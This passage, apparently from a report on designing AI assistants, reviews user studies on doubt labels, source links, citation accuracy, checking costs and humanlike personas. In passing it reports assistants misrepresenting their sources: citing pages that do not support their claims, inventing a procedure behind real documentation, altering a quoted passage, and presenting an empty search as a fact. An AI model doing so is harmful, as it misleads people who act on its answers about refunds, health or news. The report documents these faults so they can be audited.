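The limited evidence from AI answers is more reassuring than the evidence from headlines. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people who saw a wrong answer with no doubt attached answered correctly 33.0% of the time if none of the AI's other answers expressed doubt, 32.8% if some expressed impersonal doubt, and 43.6% if some expressed first-person doubt. Marking some answers therefore did not seem to make unmarked wrong answers more credible, and first-person doubt may have made people warier of them. But in the two groups that saw doubt, half of the AI's answers expressed it, which may have made the whole system seem unreliable. Marking only one answer in seven or eight might have a different effect.

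Pennycook and colleagues found that the extra credibility disappeared when they also labelled some true headlines as verified, because people could then see that a headline with no label had not been checked. An organisation could do the same by labelling answers that its staff have approved, such as standard replies to common questions. Green highlighting based on token probabilities is not a substitute, because it shows only that the model gave those words a high probability, and a wrong refund deadline can have a high probability too. A test of any marking scheme should therefore include planted, unmarked errors and compare how often people accept them with how often they accept the same errors when no answers are marked.

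## Whether people open source links and what the links do to trust

A source link can protect people from a wrong answer, but it can also make the answer more convincing. Someone with doubts can open the link and check the answer against the page. Others take the link as a sign that the assistant did research, which gives them less reason to open it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. One said a link makes it seem "like they actually went in and did research". Another said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush. Whether links help therefore depends on how many people open them and how much more the rest trust an answer because it has links.

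### Links and explanations in one experiment

Kim and colleagues tested links and explanations together in the experiment that supplied the sample-size planning figure given earlier. Their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, each with help from one answer by an invented assistant called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and had three links or none. Each participant saw all eight combinations once.

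The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
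| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (out of 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (out of 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers and seemed to raise agreement with right ones. The rise for right answers was not significant on its own, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was significant (p = 0.002). Organisations want this pattern, but few of the signals tested so far have produced it.

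Participants often agreed with wrong answers partly because they found them more plausible than the right ones, and many would probably have chosen them without any help. Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants for their own answer first, so 68.2% is not a measure of overreliance. The ten-point fall is still an effect of the links, because the researchers randomly decided which questions came with links.

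Adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation, but by only 5.9 points when there was one. People also opened links slightly less often when they had an explanation to read (for 23.6% of answers, against 28.1%), though this difference was not quite significant.

Some explanations did help people spot mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

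The best combination of links and explanations depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time, and at that rate links without an explanation led to the most correct final answers (52.6%, against 51.5% with both). If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, links and explanations together would lead to 74.2% correct answers, explanations alone to 72.1% and links alone to 69.2%. The two designs with links would do equally well at an accuracy of about 57%. An organisation with a reasonably accurate assistant therefore has reason to add links, but not to remove explanations to make people use the links.

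### What happened when people opened a link

Most participants never opened a link. Overall, people opened one for 25.0% of wrong answers and 26.6% of right ones, so whether they checked had little to do with whether the answer was right.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Opening a link may not have caused the difference, because people chose whether to do it. The 45 participants who opened links every time accounted for 180 of the 318 answers for which someone opened a link, and they may have been more careful or better informed. The comparison could also understate the benefit of opening a link, if people did so mainly when a question baffled them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group to open links.

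Other evidence also suggests that opening links helped. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. People also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a link (2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08), so they were probably reading the pages.

Most people still accepted the wrong answers, mainly because they opened no links in three quarters of these cases. Even those who opened a link were wrong 63% of the time. They had to find the relevant fact on a full web page, which may not have plainly contradicted Theta. Kim and colleagues collected the links for wrong answers by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why the wrong answer was correct. They then kept three at random, so the most useful page may have been left out.

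People who were shown links but opened none were right slightly more often than people who saw no links (24.2% against 19.5%), though this could be due to chance or to differences between the people. This result is more reassuring, because people who opened none should have done worse if links made unchecked wrong answers more convincing. They also spent hardly any longer on each question than people without links, which counts against the idea that seeing a link makes everyone think more slowly.

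The experiment still partly supports the worry that links make answers look checked. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Some of this increase may have come from people who used the links to find the right answer. But the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question also fell, from 65.3% to 47.1%, even though most people were about to submit a wrong answer.

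Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources. If a service links to sources for only some answers, users may therefore reject correct answers that have no link.

### Trust in links that people have not opened

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a website ten questions of their own, and it returned ChatGPT answers of at most three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when they moved the mouse over it.

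Some participants received valid citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for pages relevant to the answer. Others received random ones from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was significant, but the difference between one and five was not.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust. Their regression, which adjusts for differences such as age and education, estimates an increase of 0.39 points for valid citations and about 0.13 for random ones. The evidence for the second figure is weak, because they report no separate test of it and the spread of the ratings implies a standard error of about 0.1, so the increase could easily be chance. They also treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all their results look more certain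 than they are. A safer reading is that irrelevant citations raised trust only a little and did not lower it.

Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%), where "checked" meant only that the mouse passed over a citation number. They must have opened the cited pages even less often. When answers had five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 when answers had one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over one of five numbers than a single number.

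People had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. In this explanation, people check because they doubt an answer, but checking could also have caused the doubt. Checking seems to have had no lasting effect on trust, because people who checked a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less. They may not have noticed that the citation was irrelevant.

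The experiment does not show that citations made people overreliant, because nobody scored the answers for accuracy. If most were right, the extra trust may have been deserved. But people mostly gave this trust without checking, so a poor link could have earned it too. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models instructed to cite their sources included a link in 85–98% of answers, but citing a source was not associated with accuracy.

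A much larger experiment found no clear effect from merely showing sources. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, which participants could see but not open. Participants who saw these icons did not differ significantly in trust or perceived accuracy from those who saw no icons or other indicators.

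This result contradicts Ding and colleagues less than it seems to, because they found an increase of only about 0.16 standard deviations. Warren and colleagues had roughly 500 people in each of the two relevant groups and corrected for comparing six designs, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. Together, the experiments suggest that links make answers look somewhat more trustworthy at most. But people had little else to judge the answers by. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure medicine.

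### How often people open links in everyday use

People using Google almost never open the sources of its AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits to these pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

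People clicked ordinary search results less often on pages with a summary (8% of visits) than on pages without one (15%). They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after visiting one without (16%). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, found that these differences remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and individual habits. They warn that they cannot tell from the data whether the summaries caused the differences.

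The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which sources the summaries cited, and some summaries may have changed by then. They counted only the first three links, and on a phone the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more". Also, many searches don't need checking. Still, the true rate would have to be many times higher to approach the 26% that Kim and colleagues recorded.

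If people open links this rarely, the links could do more harm than good even if they make wrong answers only slightly more credible. Suppose opening a link makes people 13 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. This is roughly the difference in Kim and colleagues' experiment, assuming that opening the link caused all of it. If people open links for 25% of wrong answers, they will accept about 3.2 fewer out of every 100. If they open links for 1%, they will accept 0.13 fewer. At that lower rate, the links would do more harm than good if seeing them persuaded people to accept just one more wrong answer in 500.

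People who need sources for their work behave differently. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. Users of its question-answering tool can click a citation to see an excerpt from the paper that supports the claim. Their click rate rose by 27% in relative terms between their first and fourth questions, so a rate of 10% would have become 12.7%. This suggests that people do not necessarily lose interest in sources as they do in repeated warnings, at least if the sources are useful to them.

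A low click rate can also mean people already have the evidence they need. In Asta's paper-finding tool, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% between the first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues believe the list of results, which included short summaries, had given users enough context.

### Why laboratory rates are higher

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine assistants and judge the accuracy of their answers. Even so, the students clicked on few references. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%, and the students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, but its click rate falls between those from Kim and colleagues' experiment and from everyday searches.

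| Setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, video calls with 16 people | Opened a link | 63.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opened a link | 25.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, students using ChatGPT | Clicked a reference | About 12% |
| Ding and colleagues, people's own questions | Moved the mouse over a citation | 9.8% |
| Pew Research Center, Google searches | Clicked a link in the AI summary | About 1% |

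These rates come from different tasks and measures, but they broadly fall as the setting becomes more like ordinary life. The 63.8% comes from a preliminary study in which people thought aloud while a researcher watched. Nobody watched the participants in the online experiment, but they were asked to find the correct answer, and the links were the only outside source they could use. Someone searching at home wants to get on with something else and hasn't been asked to evaluate anything.

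People's reports of their own habits are a poor guide to these rates. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 1.4% said they always did and 3.9% said they never did. Reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. These replies are compatible with very rare checking, since a person who opens one link in a hundred does verify answers some of the time.

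People could open links more often in an organisation's assistant than they do on Google. A customer about to spend £600 on a flight has more reason to check a refund rule than someone who earns $3.75 for answering trivia questions. An organisation can count how often users open links in its own service, and should keep a separate count for questions where a mistake would be expensive.

### Making links more prominent

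Two experiments varied the prominence of sources directly, but neither measured whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. In the first, He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to use an AI search assistant and write a short essay on a controversial topic, such as universal health care. One group saw no sources. The other four saw the same source details in different layouts:

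- a list above the answer that opened with a click
- a card that appeared when the mouse was over a citation
- a list of cards that was always visible below the answer
- a sidebar of cards, each level with the passage it supported.

People moved the mouse over source cards 24 to 27 times on average in the two layouts that kept them visible, and only four or five times in the other two. Visible cards cover more of the screen, so some of these movements were probably accidental. Clicks were rare in every layout, ranging from an average of 0.32 per person for the whole session with the cards that appeared under the mouse to 0.85 with the list that people had to open. People may have learned enough from a preview that they didn't need to click.

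The layouts had little effect on how credible people found the assistant. The paper also reports that the sidebar made people agree more with claims about the topic, which would be worrying if it meant that prominent sources make an assistant more persuasive. But this estimate appears to describe someone who saw no citations, and the estimated effect shrinks with each citation. At 26 citations, the average in the second experiment, more than four fifths of the effect would be gone.

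That experiment, He and Liu's *Seeing to Think?* (2026), tested the same four layouts on 372 people. Participants had to watch a video about the source display and cite at least four sources in their essays, so they had far more reason to open sources than a customer would. They read for an average of 69 seconds with the list they had to open, 52 with the sidebar, 41 with the visible list and 23 with the pop-up cards. Layout had no significant effect on trust.

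The sidebar did help people use many sources at once. As the number of citations grew, essays written with the sidebar improved in critical thinking scores relative to those written with the closed list. But the estimates imply that the sidebar overtook the list only at around 18 citations. A customer who asks one question and receives two or three links is unlikely to benefit from a sidebar.

The other studies did not vary how prominent the links were, but they suggest what effect prominence might have. Kim and colleagues recommend highlighting links or placing them above the explanation, which is reasonable because explanations may discourage people from opening them. People hardly ever click the sources in Google's summaries, even though these appear near the top of the page on a computer, so a good position is not enough. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the first link adds some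 unearned trust even if nobody opens it, and that increasing the number from one to five adds little more. An organisation should therefore make a link prominent only if the page supports the answer.

To test whether prominent source links reduce overreliance, an organisation would have to show people the same planted errors with ordinary links and with prominent ones. If people accepted 68% of wrong answers with ordinary links and 63% with prominent ones, a reliable test would need about 1,400 wrong answers in each group. An increase in mouse movements over the sources would be much easier to detect, but it would not show that anyone had avoided a mistake.

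## Building citations that can be checked

A source link protects readers only if they can use the linked page to tell when an answer is wrong. The page may not exist, may be about something else, may cover the right subject without supporting the claim, or may be out of date.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, documents several of these faults. For the study, 22 public broadcasters reviewed answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Norway's NRK received convincing links that led nowhere. When Belgium's VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak as a source. In an answer for Germany's ARD, Perplexity described Viktor Orbán's rule and cited a news report that did not contain that description.

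An unsupported claim is hardest to notice when the cited page is real and relevant. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives an example from a research assistant made up of several AI agents. One agent invented a procedure, including commands, for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service, and cited Google's real documentation on the subject. Someone who only checked that the link opened would have found nothing wrong.

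Pages also change. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared Google's AI summaries with the pages they cited. Many weather answers didn't match because the forecasts had since changed. Outdated pages can also stay online, so an organisation's assistant might link to last year's refund policy. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source must suit the reader's situation, such as the part of the UK they live in.

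### Retrieving a source first or attaching one afterwards

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds sources before it writes an answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains that the software usually splits documents into short passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. The software then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model, so the citation can point to text the model received.

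A system can also write the answer first, from what the model learned in training, and then search for pages that seem to agree with it. This is riskier because the search tends to find something even when the answer is wrong. If the model has invented a 90-day refund deadline, for example, the search may well return a real page about refunds.

A model that cannot search may invent its references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of several downloadable models, all without internet access. The newer versions cited far more, so each answer contained more invented references, although the share that was invented rose for some models and fell for others. The paper suggests that training with web search taught the models to cite routinely, and that they keep doing so when they cannot search.

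Retrieving sources first does not guarantee a good citation either, because the model can add material from memory or cite the wrong passage. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also tested the companies' models directly. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were based on pages the assistant had found but never cited. An organisation can prevent some of these faults by recording which passages the model received and allowing links only to those.

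### Citation precision and recall

Two measures from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early study of AI search, separate missing support from bad links:

- Citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations ÷ all claims that need support
- Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer about cancelling a flight makes 10 claims and has 12 links. An auditor reads the linked pages and finds that they fully support 6 of the claims, so recall is 60%. Nine of the links support the claim they accompany, so precision is 75%. If the airline deletes the other three links, precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 60% because four claims still lack full support. An audit that reports only precision would not reveal these gaps. In 2023, Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% but a recall of 58.7%.

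Auditors also have to decide whether partial support counts. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real sources in three AI models' answers to biomedical research questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%, while 15.9% of citations pointed to the wrong paper. Precision is 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it does not. Partial support should not count for a refund rule, because the missing part may be the exception that applies to the customer.

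Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, scored Google's AI summaries of health questions against criteria written by physicians. Summaries whose statements matched their sources more often were no more accurate. An organisation needs to audit the answers as well as the citations.

### How accurate current citations are

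Most links from current assistants lead to real pages, but those pages often don't support the claims.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, four assistants, mid-2025 | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Amani and colleagues, four chatbots | Invented links | 1–2% |
| Amani and colleagues, four chatbots | Claims not supported by any page the assistant found | At least 15–20% |
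| Xu and colleagues, Google summaries, spring 2026 | Claims not supported by any page the summary cited | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, Google health summaries, September 2026 | Cited statements that their cited pages did not support | About 43% |

Gemini accounts for much of the EBU and BBC figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The assistants had been asked to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, and Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to it, so ordinary questions might have produced fewer faults. The companies have since replaced these models. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a later test by Forum AI, in which 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because that figure combines all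 three, we can't tell from it how many answers had bad sources.

The two audits of Google's summaries seem to conflict, especially on health. Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of claims in health summaries agreed with the cited pages, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated that only 56.7% of cited statements had support. Xu's team used popular searches and compared each claim with every page the summary cited. Agnoli's team used longer medical questions and looked for support only in the pages attached to each statement, so a correct source attached to the wrong sentence did not count. Question length probably does not explain most of the gap, because Agnoli's results were similar for short questions.

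Both figures are uncertain. Agnoli's team used software that was stricter than human reviewers, and the corrected estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Xu's team could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%.

The precision figure also leaves out statements with no citation. Agnoli's team found 12,175 cited statements that it could check and another 4,996 factual statements without a citation. If 56.7% of the cited statements had support, a patient who checked every factual statement would have found a supporting citation for only about 40% of them (the recall).

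### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who ran the five experiments on explanations mentioned earlier, treat checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against what they expect to gain. For a customer reading an assistant's answer, a simple version of the calculation is

value of checking = believed chance of error × loss from the error × chance that checking reveals it

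Suppose a customer thinks there is a 2% chance that the answer is wrong, would lose £40 if it were, and has an 80% chance of spotting the error by checking. The check is worth 0.02 × £40 × 0.8 = £0.64. If the customer values their time at £15 an hour, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about two and a half minutes. A one-minute check, which costs £0.25, is therefore worth doing, but a five-minute check costs £1.25 and isn't.

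The customer may be wrong about the chance of error. If the real chance is 10%, the check is worth £3.20, enough to justify five minutes, but a customer who believes it is 2% will still skip it. Warnings are meant to correct that belief. Better citations save time or make the error easier to find, so checking becomes worthwhile even for someone who ignores the warning. If a poor link cuts the chance of spotting the error to 20%, the check is worth only £0.16 to a customer who believes the 2% figure, too little to justify even one minute.

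People don't do this calculation before clicking, and habit also affects whether they check. Yazan and colleagues paid participants only £0.10 per question, equal to 24 seconds' pay at £15 an hour, yet some checked every answer. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting what one person will do.

The Google summaries that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each. Spending a minute checking each claim would cost more than £3 per summary, which is why nobody checks everything. A customer mainly needs to check the claim they are about to act on, such as a deadline or a price, so that claim should have the best link.

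### Choosing the design

Most of the advice that follows from this calculation is based on reasoning. User experiments have covered parts of it, but they mostly measured trust or attention rather than whether people avoided errors.

| Choice | What the calculation favours | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Beside the claim | He and Liu compared layouts but did not measure acceptance of wrong answers |
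| Destination | The relevant passage | Reasoning only |
| Quotation | The supporting words, shown with the answer | *PaperTrail* found lower trust but no significant change in reliance |
| Publisher and date | Visible before the click | Reasoning only |
| Number of links | As few as will support the claim | Ding and colleagues found little difference in trust between one and five |
| No source found | A plain notice and another way to check | Some of Kim and colleagues' participants rejected answers without sources, but the experiment did not test a notice |

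Google's summaries typically cite eight pages. If a summary listed all eight at the end and only one supported the claim, a reader opening them in random order would need to open 4.5 on average to find it. At a minute each, that would take about £1.13 of the reader's time, more than the £0.64 the check is worth. A link beside the claim needs only one visit, provided it is the right link. Amani and colleagues found that a substantial share of claims were supported by a different link elsewhere in the answer.

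A citation link should open at the relevant heading or highlight the relevant sentence. If it only opens a long policy, the customer has to find the rule, which may turn a one-minute check into a five-minute one. Linking to a home page is worse. Ukraine's Suspilne, one of the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study, noted that assistants sometimes cited front pages, which made checking almost impossible.

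Quoting the supporting sentence under the answer could reduce the check to a few seconds. The software should copy the sentence from the stored document, because a model may alter it. Gemini, for example, changed the words of a Radio France programme while presenting them as a direct quotation. The excerpt also has to include any exceptions the source gives, or it will make a misleading answer more convincing. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a related design that highlights the data behind a claim. People tended to see correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without any explanation. This could help avoid underreliance, but it doesn't show that people would catch an error.

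**Publisher and date.** A label such as "Fare conditions, updated 3 November 2026" lets a customer reject an old page without opening it. Naming the publisher matters more when an assistant searches the whole web. In the news study, assistants cited an eBay listing for facts about Chinese exports and used satirical columns as factual sources. But an answer can cite a well-labelled page and still be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found that summaries citing pages with clearer authorship, dates and disclosures scored very slightly worse on accuracy and completeness.

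**Number of links.** Extra links take time to read and are not a sign of quality. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, of which 8.5% did not open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 11, of which 4.2% did not. Perplexity once gave NRK 19 links but referred to only three in its answer. A second link is worth adding when it supports a part of the claim that the first does not cover.

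### Testing links before users see them

A short program can remove dead links. Rao and colleagues wrote one that tests whether a link opens and, if it doesn't, looks for an old copy in the Internet Archive. A page with an archived copy has probably moved or closed, while one that was never archived probably never existed. When three models could use the program while answering, their share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model did much worse because it kept suggesting links that the program had already rejected.

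Testing whether a page supports a claim is harder. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that splits legal answers into single claims and compares each with its citation. Two legally trained reviewers examined 148 claims. They agreed that about 80% of the claims the tool flagged needed attention, and these made up about 88% of all the claims they questioned. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a sample in which three quarters of the claims were flagged. The figures imply that the reviewers questioned roughly a third of the claims the tool passed. In ordinary use, where most claims would pass, the tool could therefore miss a much larger share of the faults. An organisation can use such a tool to find bad citations, but should not label the remaining answers "verified".

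### What to show when there is no source

Removing bad links will leave some claims without a source, and some answers have no sources to begin with. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested models on mental health questions. GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only about half of its 380 requests and answered the rest at length without citations. Google's summaries lacked sources most often on questions that Agnoli and colleagues judged to be high-risk (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

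When an organisation's assistant finds no source for an answer, it should not cite a loosely related page instead. For a question about opening hours, it could give the answer and say that it found no source. For a question about a refund or a medicine, it would be safer to withhold the answer and offer a telephone number or a member of staff. Otherwise the customer has to find a source alone, a slow check that people tend to skip. A notice might make people more careful, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it could also make them reject correct answers.

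When a search finds nothing, the assistant must say only that, and not present the lack of results as a fact about the subject. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Other broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study found assistants claiming that the broadcasters hadn't covered a story when they had. An airline's assistant should tell a customer "I couldn't find a rule about this", not "There is no rule about this".

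## Choosing a persona: humanlike, machine-like or modest

An airline's assistant that tells a customer it found no refund rule could call itself David and show a photograph of a person, or call itself bot#156 and show a picture of a computer. The second persona may remind the customer that software wrote the answer and that software makes mistakes.

An organisation can choose each part of a persona separately:

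- the name
- the picture, which may be a photograph, a drawing or an abstract avatar such as GOV.UK Chat's
- the voice, if the assistant speaks
- the way it refers to itself, for example as "I" or "the system"
- its warmth, including small talk, praise and emojis
- the expertise it claims, for example as a travel expert or a trainee

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphic design, the humanlike cues that designers add on purpose, from anthropomorphism, which occurs when users attribute human traits to the system. Users may attribute agency, such as the ability to plan and communicate, or experience, such as feelings and consciousness. Designers control only the cues, so they need an experiment to find out how users interpret them.

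### The argument for a plainly artificial assistant

The case for bot#156 rests on three premises:

1. Humanlike cues lead people to attribute a mind to the assistant.
2. People who attribute a mind to the assistant trust it more.
3. People who trust the assistant more accept more of its wrong answers.

If all three are true, removing the cues should reduce overreliance. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) similarly argues that conversation itself may lead users to believe that a chatbot "knows" or "cares". They may therefore trust it sooner and more strongly than they would trust a factory control system, and with less regard for how well it performs.

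Even then, the argument could fail in practice. The effect may weaken at each step and end up making little difference to what people accept. People may also trust a machine-like persona for different reasons.

### Which cues make an assistant seem human

People see a chatbot as humanlike even when it has no humanlike persona. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, which was told not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious.

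The figure for consciousness is probably due in part to participants being asked about it, because fewer than 0.5% mentioned it when they explained in their own words what had seemed human or not. They more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and the speed of its replies (22.5%). An organisation cannot remove most of these cues without making its assistant worse.

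In a second experiment, the same researchers varied the chatbot's design and warmth for 2,400 people in six countries. The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and varying response times, while the machine-like design had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent delivery. Each version was either warm and empathetic or mainly factual. On a five-point scale, humanlike design raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.20 points, warmth raised them by 0.18, and the two together raised them by 0.39. None of this significantly changed how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

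*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested three parts of a persona separately. Its 1,256 participants, mostly Americans, received an investment recommendation from a simulated financial adviser. The table shows how much each humanlike cue raised ratings of humanlikeness on a seven-point scale.

| Change to the adviser | Rise in perceived humanlikeness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
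| Friendly, conversational style instead of a procedural one | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| Photograph of a person instead of a computer | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| "David" instead of "bot#156" | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Replacing a human name with a code therefore probably does little by itself. An organisation that wants its assistant to seem like a machine has to change how the assistant writes, which takes more work than changing its name and icon.

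The way people describe the technology can also matter, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports. But small changes of wording may have little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans articles that described AI either in human terms, such as how models "think", or in mechanical ones. The wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' views about responsibility for harm, loss of control or safety testing. Separate articles about the dangers of AI did change views, so the experiment could detect a change. Removing human terms from a help page is therefore unlikely to make customers much warier of the assistant.

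### Whether seeming human wins trust

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Schimmelpfennig's team measured trust with a game played for money. Each participant received 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. People sent about as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, and statistical tests ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Trust ratings did not rise significantly either, although people sent more messages to the most humanlike version.

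The game doesn't show much about whether people would believe a chatbot about a refund rule. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, so they were betting on how generous it would be rather than how much it knew. They had also been chatting with it about everyday subjects such as food, where a wrong answer has no consequences.

The results differed by country. Humanlike versions raised Brazilian participants' stated trust in AI, but in Japan the version with humanlike design and no added warmth lowered it. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. The researchers also made 108 comparisons (three humanlike versions against the plainest one, on six outcomes in six countries), of which about five would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. They describe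 the country results as exploratory. An international bank has reason to test its persona in each market, but not to assume that Brazilians prefer a humanlike persona and the Japanese a machine-like one.

Reani and colleagues found that none of the changes to their financial adviser significantly altered trust in its competence or goodwill. But people who saw the adviser as more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill. They infer that the cues work indirectly, by making the adviser seem human. People who like chatbots may also just rate them higher on everything. In Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), *COMPANIONSIM*, frequent users of AI rated chatbots higher on both humanlikeness and trust.

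The most humanlike adviser scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on humanlikeness than the most machine-like one. Even if the whole correlation of 0.39 were causal, that difference would raise trust in the adviser's competence by only about 0.14 standard deviations. With about 157 people per version, a comparison of those two versions would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.32 standard deviations. The experiment therefore cannot rule out the second premise, but it suggests that a persona has only a modest effect on trust.

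Some humanlike behaviour may even reduce trust. Anthis and colleagues had 628 Americans, then 3,646 people in four countries, rate transcripts of simulated conversations. Chatbots that behaved like companions, for example by claiming feelings or calling the user "darling", scored slightly lower for likability and for trust in their competence. Chatbots that stated they were AI also scored slightly lower on both measures in the first study. The raters only read the conversations, and an endearment may put off an onlooker more than the person it addresses.

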